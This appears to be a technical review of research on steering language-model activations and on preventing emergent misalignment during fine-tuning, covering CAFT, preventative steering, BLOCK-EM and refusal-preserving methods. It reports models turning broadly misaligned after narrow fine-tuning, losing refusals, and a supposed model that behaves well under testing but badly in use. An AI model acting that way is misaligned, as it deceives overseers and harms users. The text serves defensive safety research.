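Identical distributions have a distance of 0. Suppose q gives Wednesday a probability of 0.8 and Tuesday and Thursday 0.1 each. A slightly less certain answer, with 0.6 on Wednesday and 0.2 on each neighbour, is 0.02 away. An answer split equally between Monday and Thursday is 1.5 away. The table shows the totals over the 50 points. A lower total is closer to the model's normal behaviour.

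| Task | Questions available | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved paths were 2.8 times closer to normal behaviour.

The team also worked backwards from behaviour to activations. They started with a straight path and used an optimiser to adjust it until the model's answers followed the curve of normal answers. The path bent towards the activation curve, even though the optimiser's target came only from the answers. For weekdays, months and letters, the path fit the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

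In another experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to a five-by-five grid and gave the model long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering along the sheet could change the model's vertical position on the grid while barely changing its horizontal position, and vice versa. This is a small example of the selectivity that control requires.

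### Does the curve make the difference?

The comparison in the table is flawed because the two edits differ in more than the shape of their paths. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the part within the 64 chosen dimensions and kept the rest of the question's own activation. The curved edit therefore preserved more of the original activation for reasons unrelated to its shape, which may explain some of the 2.8-fold improvement. The optimisation experiment avoids this problem by comparing paths within the same 64 dimensions, so it seems to be the stronger evidence that the curve matters.

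*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both paths to 64 dimensions. The curved path's advantage almost disappeared. For weekdays, the straight path scored 0.1014 and the curved path 0.1011, on a different scale from the one above. The curved path did slightly better for letters and slightly worse for months and ages.

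This doesn't settle the question, because the edits were weak. At the end of either path, the intended answer was the model's most likely one for only 29% of weekday pairs and 42% of letter pairs. For months and ages, the intended answer was always the most likely one, but its probability was only 13% to 14%. Two paths that barely change the model's output will give similar results. The question still needs a comparison in which both edits replace the same part of the activation and both clearly work.

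Oozeer and colleagues also tried learning the geometry from the model's outputs. Their method needs a list of possible answers, but it doesn't need labelled questions or the order of the answers. It reached the intended weekday 76% of the time and stayed much closer to normal behaviour for weekdays and months, but it did worse than both simpler paths for letters and ages. They acknowledge that this comparison is also uneven, because their method replaced the whole activation and the simpler ones did not.

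A more basic limit of all these experiments is that the straight and curved paths have the same endpoints and differ only in between. Someone who wants the model to answer "Wednesday" can insert Wednesday's average activation directly, without following a path. A curve would be useful for partial changes or for values without examples, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted theirs through every value they steered to. Partial changes may also mean little for discrete concepts, as Gupta and colleagues found when they moved activations halfway between weekdays.

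### Steering a predicted distribution

The mean of a set of numbers does vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used it to separate an intended change from a side effect. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its output probabilities give the mean and spread of its predicted distribution.

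With the spread fixed at 100, activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. The team tried to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. The straight-line method added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This could bring the predicted mean to 500, but it also made the spread much too large. Following a spline through the averages instead moved the mean to 500 and kept the spread much closer to 100.

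The model's predictions also spread out temporarily without steering, when the numbers in a prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. In the steering experiment, a wide spread counts as an error because the researchers had specified in advance that the spread should stay at 100. Few steering experiments have such a clear standard for side effects.

The team also tested directions from linear probes. A probe could identify the mean with up to 99% accuracy, but a straight step along the difference between the probe directions for 300 and 700 again distorted the distribution. Following the gradual change in the probe directions kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500. So high probe accuracy didn't guarantee a good steering direction, which agrees with what Braun found for behaviours. The experiments cover only numerical sequences, and Sarfati and colleagues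 expect continuous quantities such as the mean to be harder to identify in ordinary language.

### Curveball Steering

For a trait like power-seeking, nobody knows in advance what curve to fit. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) try to find curved coordinates from examples with and without the trait, using polynomial kernel PCA. This method adds products of the activation's entries, such as squares, before applying principal component analysis, so a straight line in the expanded space can be a curve in the original one.

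Writing out all the products would take far too much space, but PCA only needs dot products between the expanded activations. A short formula gives these directly:

k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)ᵖ

Here γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. For example, let x = (1, 2), y = (3, 1), γ = 0 and p = 2. Their dot product is 5, so k is 5² = 25. We get the same result if we expand each pair (a, b) to (a², √2ab, b²) and take the dot product of the expanded vectors, which is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

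To steer, the method converts an activation to kernel coordinates, moves it in a straight line along the direction from the mean without the trait to the mean with it, and converts the result back. The conversion back is approximate because no exact formula exists. The method then restores the part of the original activation that the coordinates did not capture. The same step in kernel coordinates can move two activations in different directions and by different amounts, which does not happen in ordinary steering.

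The researchers first used artificial data on spheres, where they could set the curvature. On nearly flat surfaces, straight steering and Curveball performed about equally well. On strongly curved ones, straight steering pushed points far from the data, about three times as far as Curveball did.

They then compared Curveball with linear steering on eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Curveball won 10 of the 16 comparisons, lost 5 and tied 1, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong. It won seven of the eight comparisons that used two-option questions about traits such as power-seeking. In the other eight, where another model rated free writing for traits such as humour and sadness, it won three, lost four and tied one.

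Some differences were very large. Curveball raised Phi's probability of choosing the answer that accepts human correction by 93 percentage points, compared with 2 for straight steering. But straight steering raised Llama's rudeness score by 86 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26 for Curveball. Straight steering had almost no effect on Phi's answers to any of the two-option questions, so a weak baseline may explain part of Curveball's advantage there. These results measure only how strongly each trait appeared, so they don't show whether Curveball does less damage to other abilities.

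Raval and colleagues attribute the successes to curvature, which they estimate by comparing distances along a learned surface with straight-line distances. Their ratio is hard to interpret because it measures the first distance in the space of activations and the second in a compressed space. Even a flat surface would give a ratio of 2 if the model had stretched it to twice its size. The artificial spheres are better evidence that curvature can matter, but they don't show how curved real traits are.

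### Beyond known shapes

The clearest results come from templated questions about concepts with a well-known order, where the answer is itself a value of the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues say that more abstract concepts, such as refusal, flattery and persuasion, remain to be tested. These concepts may show up only over a whole response, whereas the experiments measure a single next token. They are also unsure whether a single manifold is the right description of such concepts.

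A broader benchmark gives little reason to expect that geometric methods will automatically do better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested 23 methods on two Gemma models, and every form of activation steering that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The methods included Spherical Steering, which rotates an activation without changing its length, and ODESteer, which takes many small steps through a learned field of directions. One test, on Gemma-2-2B, left out methods that improved the overall score by less than 0.1, which excluded both of these but not the plain difference of means. The benchmark didn't include manifold steering or Curveball, and its concepts may not have had curved structure to exploit.

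Steering can also adapt to context without a fitted shape. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained small additions to a model's attention weights on pairs of better and worse answers for many concepts. Because attention depends on the surrounding text, the same additions shift activations differently in different contexts. On AxBench, the method scored 1.55 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting. Its average shift agreed with the ordinary steering vector more closely for some concepts than for others, so a straight direction may be a good approximation for some of them. Like the trained vectors that did well on AxBench earlier, the method doesn't rely on a geometric finding.

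Fitting a curve also takes more data and more decisions than finding a direction. For manifold steering, researchers have to label the values, choose the layer and number of dimensions, and decide whether the curve closes. The team also needed to know the order of letters and ages beforehand, although it could read the order of weekdays and months from the activations. Templates made the data easy to produce, but a trait like politeness has no agreed list of values to put in order. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per trait for Curveball, while Braun and colleagues found that ten pairs of prompts could be enough to determine a steering vector's direction. Curveball may also slow the model down, since it has to convert each new activation into kernel coordinates and back as the model writes.

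## Removing, adding or penalising a concept direction during fine-tuning

Steering lasts only while the edits run, so several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead edit or measure a concept direction during fine-tuning, when the weights change. The aim is to teach the model the task without also teaching it an unwanted trait.

### Several solutions can fit the same data

A model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws could learn only to write such code, or it could learn to act like a malicious assistant, who would write the same code. Both fit the training data, but they lead to very different answers when someone asks for personal advice.

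Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace the problem to how the training data was generated. The creators of the best-known insecure-code dataset asked GPT-4o for subtle flaws, as if a malicious programmer were hiding them, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona. When they presented the insecure code as teaching material instead, broad misalignment did not appear.

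A toy case shows how training arrives at one solution rather than another. Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ and x₂. The first is the feature we want the model to use, and the second is a cue that agrees with it throughout the training data. When the right answer is 1, the activation is (1, 2), and when the right answer is −1, it is (−1, −2). The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0.

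Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit every example perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only the intended feature, (0, 0.5) use only the cue, and infinitely many others mix the two. With the squared error ½(y − w · x)², each training step changes w by a multiple of

(y − w · x)x

This always points along (1, 2), so the cue's weight grows twice as fast and training ends at (0.2, 0.4). If the cue reverses after training, the activation for a right answer of 1 becomes (1, −2). The output is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign even though the training error was zero.

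If we project out the cue during training, the activation (1, 2) becomes (1, 0). Only the intended feature can now reduce the error, so every gradient step points along (1, 0). The weight w₁ therefore grows to 1, while w₂ stays at 0. When we remove the projection and test the model on (1, −2), it correctly outputs 1.

In a deep network, the projection also affects the training of the earlier layers that produce the activation. If g is the gradient just after the projection and v is the unit direction that the projection removes, the earlier layers receive g − (g · v)v. This gradient has no component along v, so it does not train them to write more of the concept into the activation at that point.

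Real models are harder to work with for at least two reasons. The cue may not lie along a single known direction, and the model may already rely on it in useful ways before fine-tuning.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, applied this projection to language models. Their method, CAFT, replaces the activation h at chosen layers with

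h − (h · v)v

throughout fine-tuning, where v is a unit vector for an unwanted concept. With several concepts, it removes the whole subspace that their directions span. The training data stay the same.

The team found candidate directions with principal component analysis and with SAEs. They used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so they didn't need examples of the bad behaviour. They then looked at the texts that activated each candidate and picked the unwanted directions. For models trained on insecure code, some candidates responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.

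CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold on this task, and the models still learned to write insecure code. Principal components worked better than SAE features, reducing misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. To test whether CAFT simply slows all learning, the team trained other models on fewer examples. Those models were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote as much vulnerable code. Directions that researchers had chosen for their meaning worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

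It is less clear whether CAFT reduces performance on the training task. Casademunt and colleagues report no loss of performance on the training distribution. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list 84.8% vulnerable code for the principal-component version of CAFT, compared with 93.9% for their own ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% for the model before fine-tuning. They seem to have taken the CAFT figure from the original work instead of rerunning the method, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

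The other two tasks were closer to the toy case, with a misleading cue in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun and ignore the link between gender and profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar, and the model had to learn which one to answer. The team tested the models on examples where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and in most of the double-question settings. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

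SAE features did better than principal components on these tasks, the reverse of the result for insecure code. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the method that used only SAE features. This version eliminated the gender cue but succeeded in only 10 of 16 double-question settings. CAFT failed, for example, when questions about subject–verb agreement were paired with questions about pronouns. The team struggled to find features that separated these two grammatical concepts, and a projection can't remove one concept and keep the other if no available direction distinguishes them.

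Removing the wrong concept can also make a model worse. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that makes predictions from medical text. Blocking SAE features related to artefacts in the data improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object more generally that a projection removes the concept altogether, including any part that the pretrained model needs for the task. They argue that the aim should be to stop fine-tuning from building a new reliance on the concept. They tested a CAFT-style projection with a direction they computed from the weight changes of an ordinary fine-tuned model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, the projection reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 1.3% without weakening the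 trained behaviour. Removing the same direction only at inference reduced them to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of 800 general questions and responded properly to only a third of the medical ones.

The projection had much less effect in another experiment, which used right-leaning financial advice from Reddit as training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. With the direction projected out during training, it still rose to 0.459. No researcher had checked what the direction meant, so the weak result may be due more to a poor choice of direction than to a flaw in CAFT.

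### Preventative steering

Preventative steering seems to do the opposite of CAFT. It adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The direction is usually a persona vector, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on answers written under a system prompt that asks for a trait, such as evil, and on answers under one that asks for the opposite. During training, the model runs with the ordinary steering edit, h + αv, at the chosen layers.

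A one-number example shows why this can work. Suppose the training answers have a trait level of 3, and the model's own level b starts at 0. Ordinary training minimises ½(3 − b)² and moves b to 3. If steering adds α = 3, the loss becomes ½(3 − b − 3)², which is already zero, so b stays at 0 and the model doesn't have the trait when the vector is removed. With α = 2, b would rise to 1 and the model would learn part of the trait, while with α = 5, b would fall to −2 and the model would learn the opposite. Inoculation prompting works in a similar way, but uses an instruction in the training prompt instead of a vector.

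Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tried the method while teaching a model new facts. Learning many new facts could make the model more willing to make things up, because it had no earlier reason to state either a new fact or an invented one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, with 20 differently worded conversations about each. Accuracy on newly worded questions rose from about 6% to 93%.

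When steering was strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, the model still answered 79% of the new questions correctly with preventative steering, compared with 37% when the vector was subtracted at inference. Subtracting the vector at inference also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering left them almost unchanged.

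Chen and Arditi also used the method on data that don't encourage bad traits, including ordinary medical answers and the model's own answers. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. This agrees with the one-number calculation. If fitting the data requires no more of the trait than the model already has, adding the vector pushes the weights away from the trait. The change was welcome here, but it means that developers can't assume preventative steering has no effect when the data are clean.

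Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared it with several other defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They wanted a defence to prevent harmful answers to general questions but still let the model learn its narrow task, even though that task was itself bad. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low, and the second is the percentage on the training topic, which should stay high.

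| Training data | No defence | Preventative steering | Selected safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Preventative steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6% on average and made incoherent answers rarer. But it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow task, except on code. This effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version, where misaligned medical answers fell from 64% to 3%. The method therefore didn't separate the trait from the task, although a developer might be glad that the model gives less bad advice.

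Steering with the evil vector had mixed effects on harmless tasks. It did not hurt learning of altered arithmetic rules, and it raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. But it prevented improvement in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Without steering, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics. With the evil vector at α = 1 it stayed at 66%, and at α = 5 it fell to 38%, probably because the vector also distorts the answers the model is supposed to learn from.

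The defence that Kaczér and colleagues recommend uses no concept direction. They mixed in ordinary, harmless conversations, choosing those that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one. Each conversation's score is roughly

(misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss

An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores 0.5. Adding the highest-scoring examples as 5% extra training data reduced general misalignment by 94.3% and preserved performance on the narrow task. Refusals were excluded because they had made the trained models less coherent. The method needs some misaligned models to begin with, but the ones used here had been trained on different topics from the one being defended.

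A preventative vector can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourage sycophancy or hallucination, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Steering against hallucination hardly changed MMLU scores or coherence, but it reduced successful attacks on the benchmark HarmBench from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hallucination itself stayed at 70% or above in every model.

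Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusals, so part of this change may be a repair. But the side effect wasn't always good. With the sycophancy vector, successful attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, though results on another benchmark improved slightly. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which might explain why the traits were so much harder to suppress.

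### BLOCK-EM

CAFT and preventative steering directly change the model's activations during fine-tuning. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) instead adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty applies only when certain SAE features move towards misalignment relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

They chose the features using causal tests as well as correlations. They first ran 44 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. They then compared the activations of about 131,000 SAE features in layer 20 and kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.

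A feature can change during fine-tuning without causing misalignment, so they tested each of the 500 by steering. They pushed the original model along the feature to see whether it became misaligned, and pushed the misaligned model the other way to see whether it recovered. This left at most 80 features. For each, they found the strongest push that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They then ranked the features by their effect at that strength and selected 20.

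The training loss is then

L = L_task + λ [ Σ₊ ReLU(z − z₀)² + Σ₋ ReLU(z₀ − z)² ]

averaged over the tokens that the model is learning to write. Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The sum Σ₊ covers features that rise with misalignment, Σ₋ covers those that fall, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a feature in Σ₊ has an activation of 2 in the original model. If training raises it to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If training lowers it to 1.5, the penalty is zero, so the model remains free to change in that direction.

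After one pass through the bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of 29 prompts were misaligned. With λ = 1,000 the figure was 21%, and with λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any increase in incoherence.

The same 20 features also worked when the training data changed. Across six domains, with λ = 13,000, they reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. A set of 42 features reduced misalignment further, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, ranging from 95% to nearly 98%.

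The selection procedure seems to have mattered. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Swapping which features the loss treated as rising or falling also weakened the effect. These comparisons are better evidence for a geometric account than success alone would be, because they show that an arbitrary penalty of the same form doesn't work.

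Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering at inference, and a penalty on any change in the model's output probabilities. Averaged over the six domains, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment the most for a given loss of task performance. The comparison is useful because it tests each method at a range of strengths. But it leaves out CAFT and the selected safety data that Kaczér and colleagues found best, so we don't know whether BLOCK-EM beats the strongest alternatives.

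BLOCK-EM also needs more advance knowledge than CAFT, because someone must first produce a misaligned model and have prompts that reveal its misalignment. Features from one bad dataset can protect training on another in a different domain, which reduces the need to repeat this work, but that is no reason to expect protection against a different kind of unwanted behaviour.

### Misalignment returns under longer training

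Those results all come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had become misaligned without reactivating the blocked features.

One explanation the researchers considered for the return of misalignment is that the SAE features changed their meaning during training, so that the penalty acted on the wrong thing. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a feature could change its role without making reconstruction worse. Another is that the layers after layer 20 learned to produce misaligned answers without the blocked features, but misalignment also returned when the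 researchers froze those layers.

The remaining explanation is that the model used other directions in layer 20. Replacing the layer-20 activation of every generated token with the original model's activation reduced misaligned answers to 0%, with no incoherence and 2% refusals, even though all later layers kept their new weights. The cause was therefore already present by layer 20, but this test can't identify the directions responsible because it replaces the whole activation.

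A second search for features supports the explanation more directly. Comparing the newly misaligned model with the original revealed 20 more features in layer 20 that could induce or repair misalignment, with about 60% of the first set's average effect. Blocking a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment consistently lower during long training but didn't eliminate it.

The toy case can show how this happens if the activation has a third entry that also carries the cue, so that it is (1, 2, 1.5) when the right answer is 1. Projecting out the second entry leaves (1, 0, 1.5), and training ends at weights of about (0.31, 0, 0.46). If both copies of the cue reverse, the output is 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38, which is wrong again. The projection removed the second entry as intended, but the model still learned the cue from the third. Optimising against an internal measurement can make that measurement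 less informative, because training favours any solution that reduces the loss without affecting what is measured.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misalignment return in a similar way with a method that restricts weight updates along a concept direction. They found the direction by comparing activations for misaligned and aligned answers. The share of misaligned answers rose from 1.0% after one pass through the insecure code to 9.8% after two. The share of vulnerable code rose from 79% to 94% over the same period, so the model learned the task and the misalignment together. When they instead took the direction from the weight changes themselves, the model gave no misaligned answers after three passes.

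These experiments kept the restriction on throughout fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the finished model again without it would make it easier for misalignment to return. Kaczér and colleagues cite an earlier study of the penalty on changes in output probabilities, in which a small amount of further training without the penalty brought misalignment back. Nobody has shown that CAFT, preventative steering or BLOCK-EM would do better.

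### Early stopping and benign fine-tuning

If misalignment grows with longer training, the simplest remedy is to stop earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved copies during training. They compared each copy with one trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one.

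That gave seven runs with misalignment. In each, the researchers looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. This copy had at least 90% of the task performance in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its misalignment rose sharply.

Early stopping needs no access to activations and is a demanding baseline for methods that do. Schreiber and Goldstein accept that CAFT gives a better trade-off between misalignment and task performance on the two models its developers tested, but point out that someone has to find and interpret directions for each new model. Their own evidence is also limited, because seven runs are not many and a difference too small to be statistically significant could still matter.

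Early stopping also depends on the model learning the task before the trait. This order was less clear when Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical data, where the task is closer to the misbehaviour, and early stopping kept untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases. The bad legal, medical and financial advice used to test preventative steering and BLOCK-EM probably poses the same difficulty, so early stopping might work less well on it than it did on code.

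Another simple remedy is to train the model again on harmless data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which takes images and text, on about 1,500 examples of racial stereotyping. Its misalignment score on unrelated images rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. Fine-tuning it again on roughly 2,000 harmless examples from a different narrow domain reduced the score to 40.8.

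Steering had less effect. At inference, Gulati and Raval subtracted the average difference between the misaligned and original models' activations. Their best setting gave a score of 50.4, but the same strength in a nearby layer left the score at 69.1, almost as high as without steering. We can't infer from this how CAFT or BLOCK-EM would have done, because those methods act during the harmful training, while Gulati and Raval tried to repair the damage afterwards.

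Gulati and Raval found that 10 principal components captured 60 to 70% of the variation in a misaligned model's activations, and took this as evidence that misalignment is confined to a small subspace that steering could target. But they analysed the activations themselves rather than the differences from the original model's activations, so the components may mostly describe ordinary features of the text and images.

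Casademunt and colleagues concede that when developers can see emergent misalignment and write data against it, good examples probably work better than CAFT. They offer CAFT for cases where that isn't possible, such as a model that behaves well whenever it is tested but badly once people use it. Early stopping would fail there too, because no test would show when to stop. CAFT could still work if a researcher recognised the unwanted concept in the activations, but in all of these experiments the researchers could check the behaviour directly.

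## Keeping weight updates away from safety-related directions

CAFT, preventative steering and BLOCK-EM are meant to stop a model from learning something unwanted. Fine-tuning can also damage something the model already does well. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school mathematics, often weakens the refusals. If refusing depends on only a few directions in the model, an obvious remedy is to find those directions and let fine-tuning change only the others.

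### Why harmless training weakens refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, some models complied with as many as 85.7% of harmful requests. In a comparable test, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

A common explanation for why further training weakens refusals is gradient conflict, in which a few training examples happen to push the weights against what safety training taught. One experiment compared training on high-conflict examples, low-conflict examples and a random selection. All three sets weakened refusals about equally, so conflict is probably not the main cause.

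Guo and colleagues think the model still detects harmful requests, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. They measured how strongly each layer's activations favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, support for refusing still rose through the later layers, but support for complying rose earlier and went higher. A few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals, which would be surprising if the model had lost the ability to detect harmful requests.

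### Directions in activations and in weights

If a model's activations have 4,096 entries, a refusal direction in activation space also has 4,096. A direction in weight space has one entry for each weight, or about 16.8 million for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights, so someone who knows only the activation direction still has to work out which weight changes would affect it.

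Suppose a matrix W turns an activation x into Wx. An update ΔW changes the output by ΔWx. To leave the output's component along a direction v unchanged for every possible x, the update has to satisfy

vᵀΔW = 0

This is one condition for each of the 4,096 columns, so protecting a single activation direction rules out 4,096 directions in weight space. Even then, updates to earlier layers can change x, which changes the output along v.

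A gradient projection works directly in weight space. Suppose a model has three weights, its safety depends on the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the fine-tuning gradient is g = (5, 0, 2). Then g · v = 3, and the projected gradient is

g − (g · v)v = (5, 0, 2) − (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (3.2, −2.4, 2)

The projected gradient is perpendicular to v, so a step along it doesn't move the weights in the safety direction. For a small step, the improvement on the task is proportional to the squared length of the projected gradient, which is 20, compared with 29 for the original gradient. The projection therefore reduces the improvement by about 31%, and the reduction would be larger if the task and safety directions were closer together.

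Researchers often use the Fisher information matrix, F, to find the weight directions that most affect a model's answers. They compute F by taking the gradient of the log-probability of a desired answer, such as a refusal, multiplying it by its transpose, and averaging over many examples. A small weight change Δ then changes the model's answers by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, so small changes have the most effect along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues.

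Guo and colleagues found that safety was concentrated in fewer directions than knowledge. The top eigenvalue made up 49% of the total they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This is encouraging for projection, which would have fewer directions to avoid. But after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the top eigenvalue for refusals in one of the last layer's MLP matrices was 11.2 times as large as before. Estimates of the sensitive directions may therefore go out of date quickly.

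### RefusalGuard

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) protects directions in activation space. It keeps the model's weights fixed and uses ReFT, which trains small modules to edit the activations at chosen layers. This protection therefore restricts these edits and only indirectly resembles a projection of weight updates.

At each edited layer, they extract a small set of perpendicular directions that the original model uses to refuse. They can extract the directions again during fine-tuning and measure how far the subspace has moved:

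drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

Here B₀ and Bₜ contain the k directions before and during fine-tuning. The symbol ‖·‖* means the sum of the singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If k = 1 and the direction turns by 60 degrees, the cosine and the drift are both 0.5.

The training loss is the task loss plus λ times the average of ‖Pδ‖², where δ is the edit to an activation and P projects it onto the original refusal subspace. For example, if refusal lies along the first axis, an edit of (3, 4) gives ‖Pδ‖² = 3² = 9. The second component adds no penalty, so the modules can still learn the task in that direction.

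The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on harmless data. The attack figures are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, given as a range across three benchmarks.

| Training data | Attacks, LoRA | Attacks, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
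| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

A loss of about two percentage points on the task seems small for this much protection, though the smaller Gemma-2-2B lost 3.7 points on mathematics.

As a stress test, Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned the models on ten harmful examples. In Llama, attacks then succeeded 69% to 75% of the time with LoRA and at most 2% of the time with RefusalGuard. The success rate was 21.5% to 27% with Circuit Breaker and 10.5% to 14.5% with RepBend, two other defences that act on activations. But RefusalGuard had the lowest accuracy of the four methods on all three tests of general ability. On mathematics it scored 67%, compared with 70.5% for RepBend and 76% for LoRA.

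LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in what they train as well as in the penalty, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect. A separate experiment isolates it by keeping the editing modules the same and varying the penalty's strength, λ. Attacks succeeded 41% of the time with no penalty, 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5, while task performance fell from 78.1% with no penalty to 77.2% and 74.9%, respectively. The penalty itself evidently protects refusals, but a stronger penalty reduces task performance more.

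### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA restricts the weight update itself. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, start from the product AB that LoRA adds to a weight matrix. They compute a Fisher matrix, build a projection P from its top eigenvectors and split the update into two parts:

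AB = P(AB) + (I − P)(AB)

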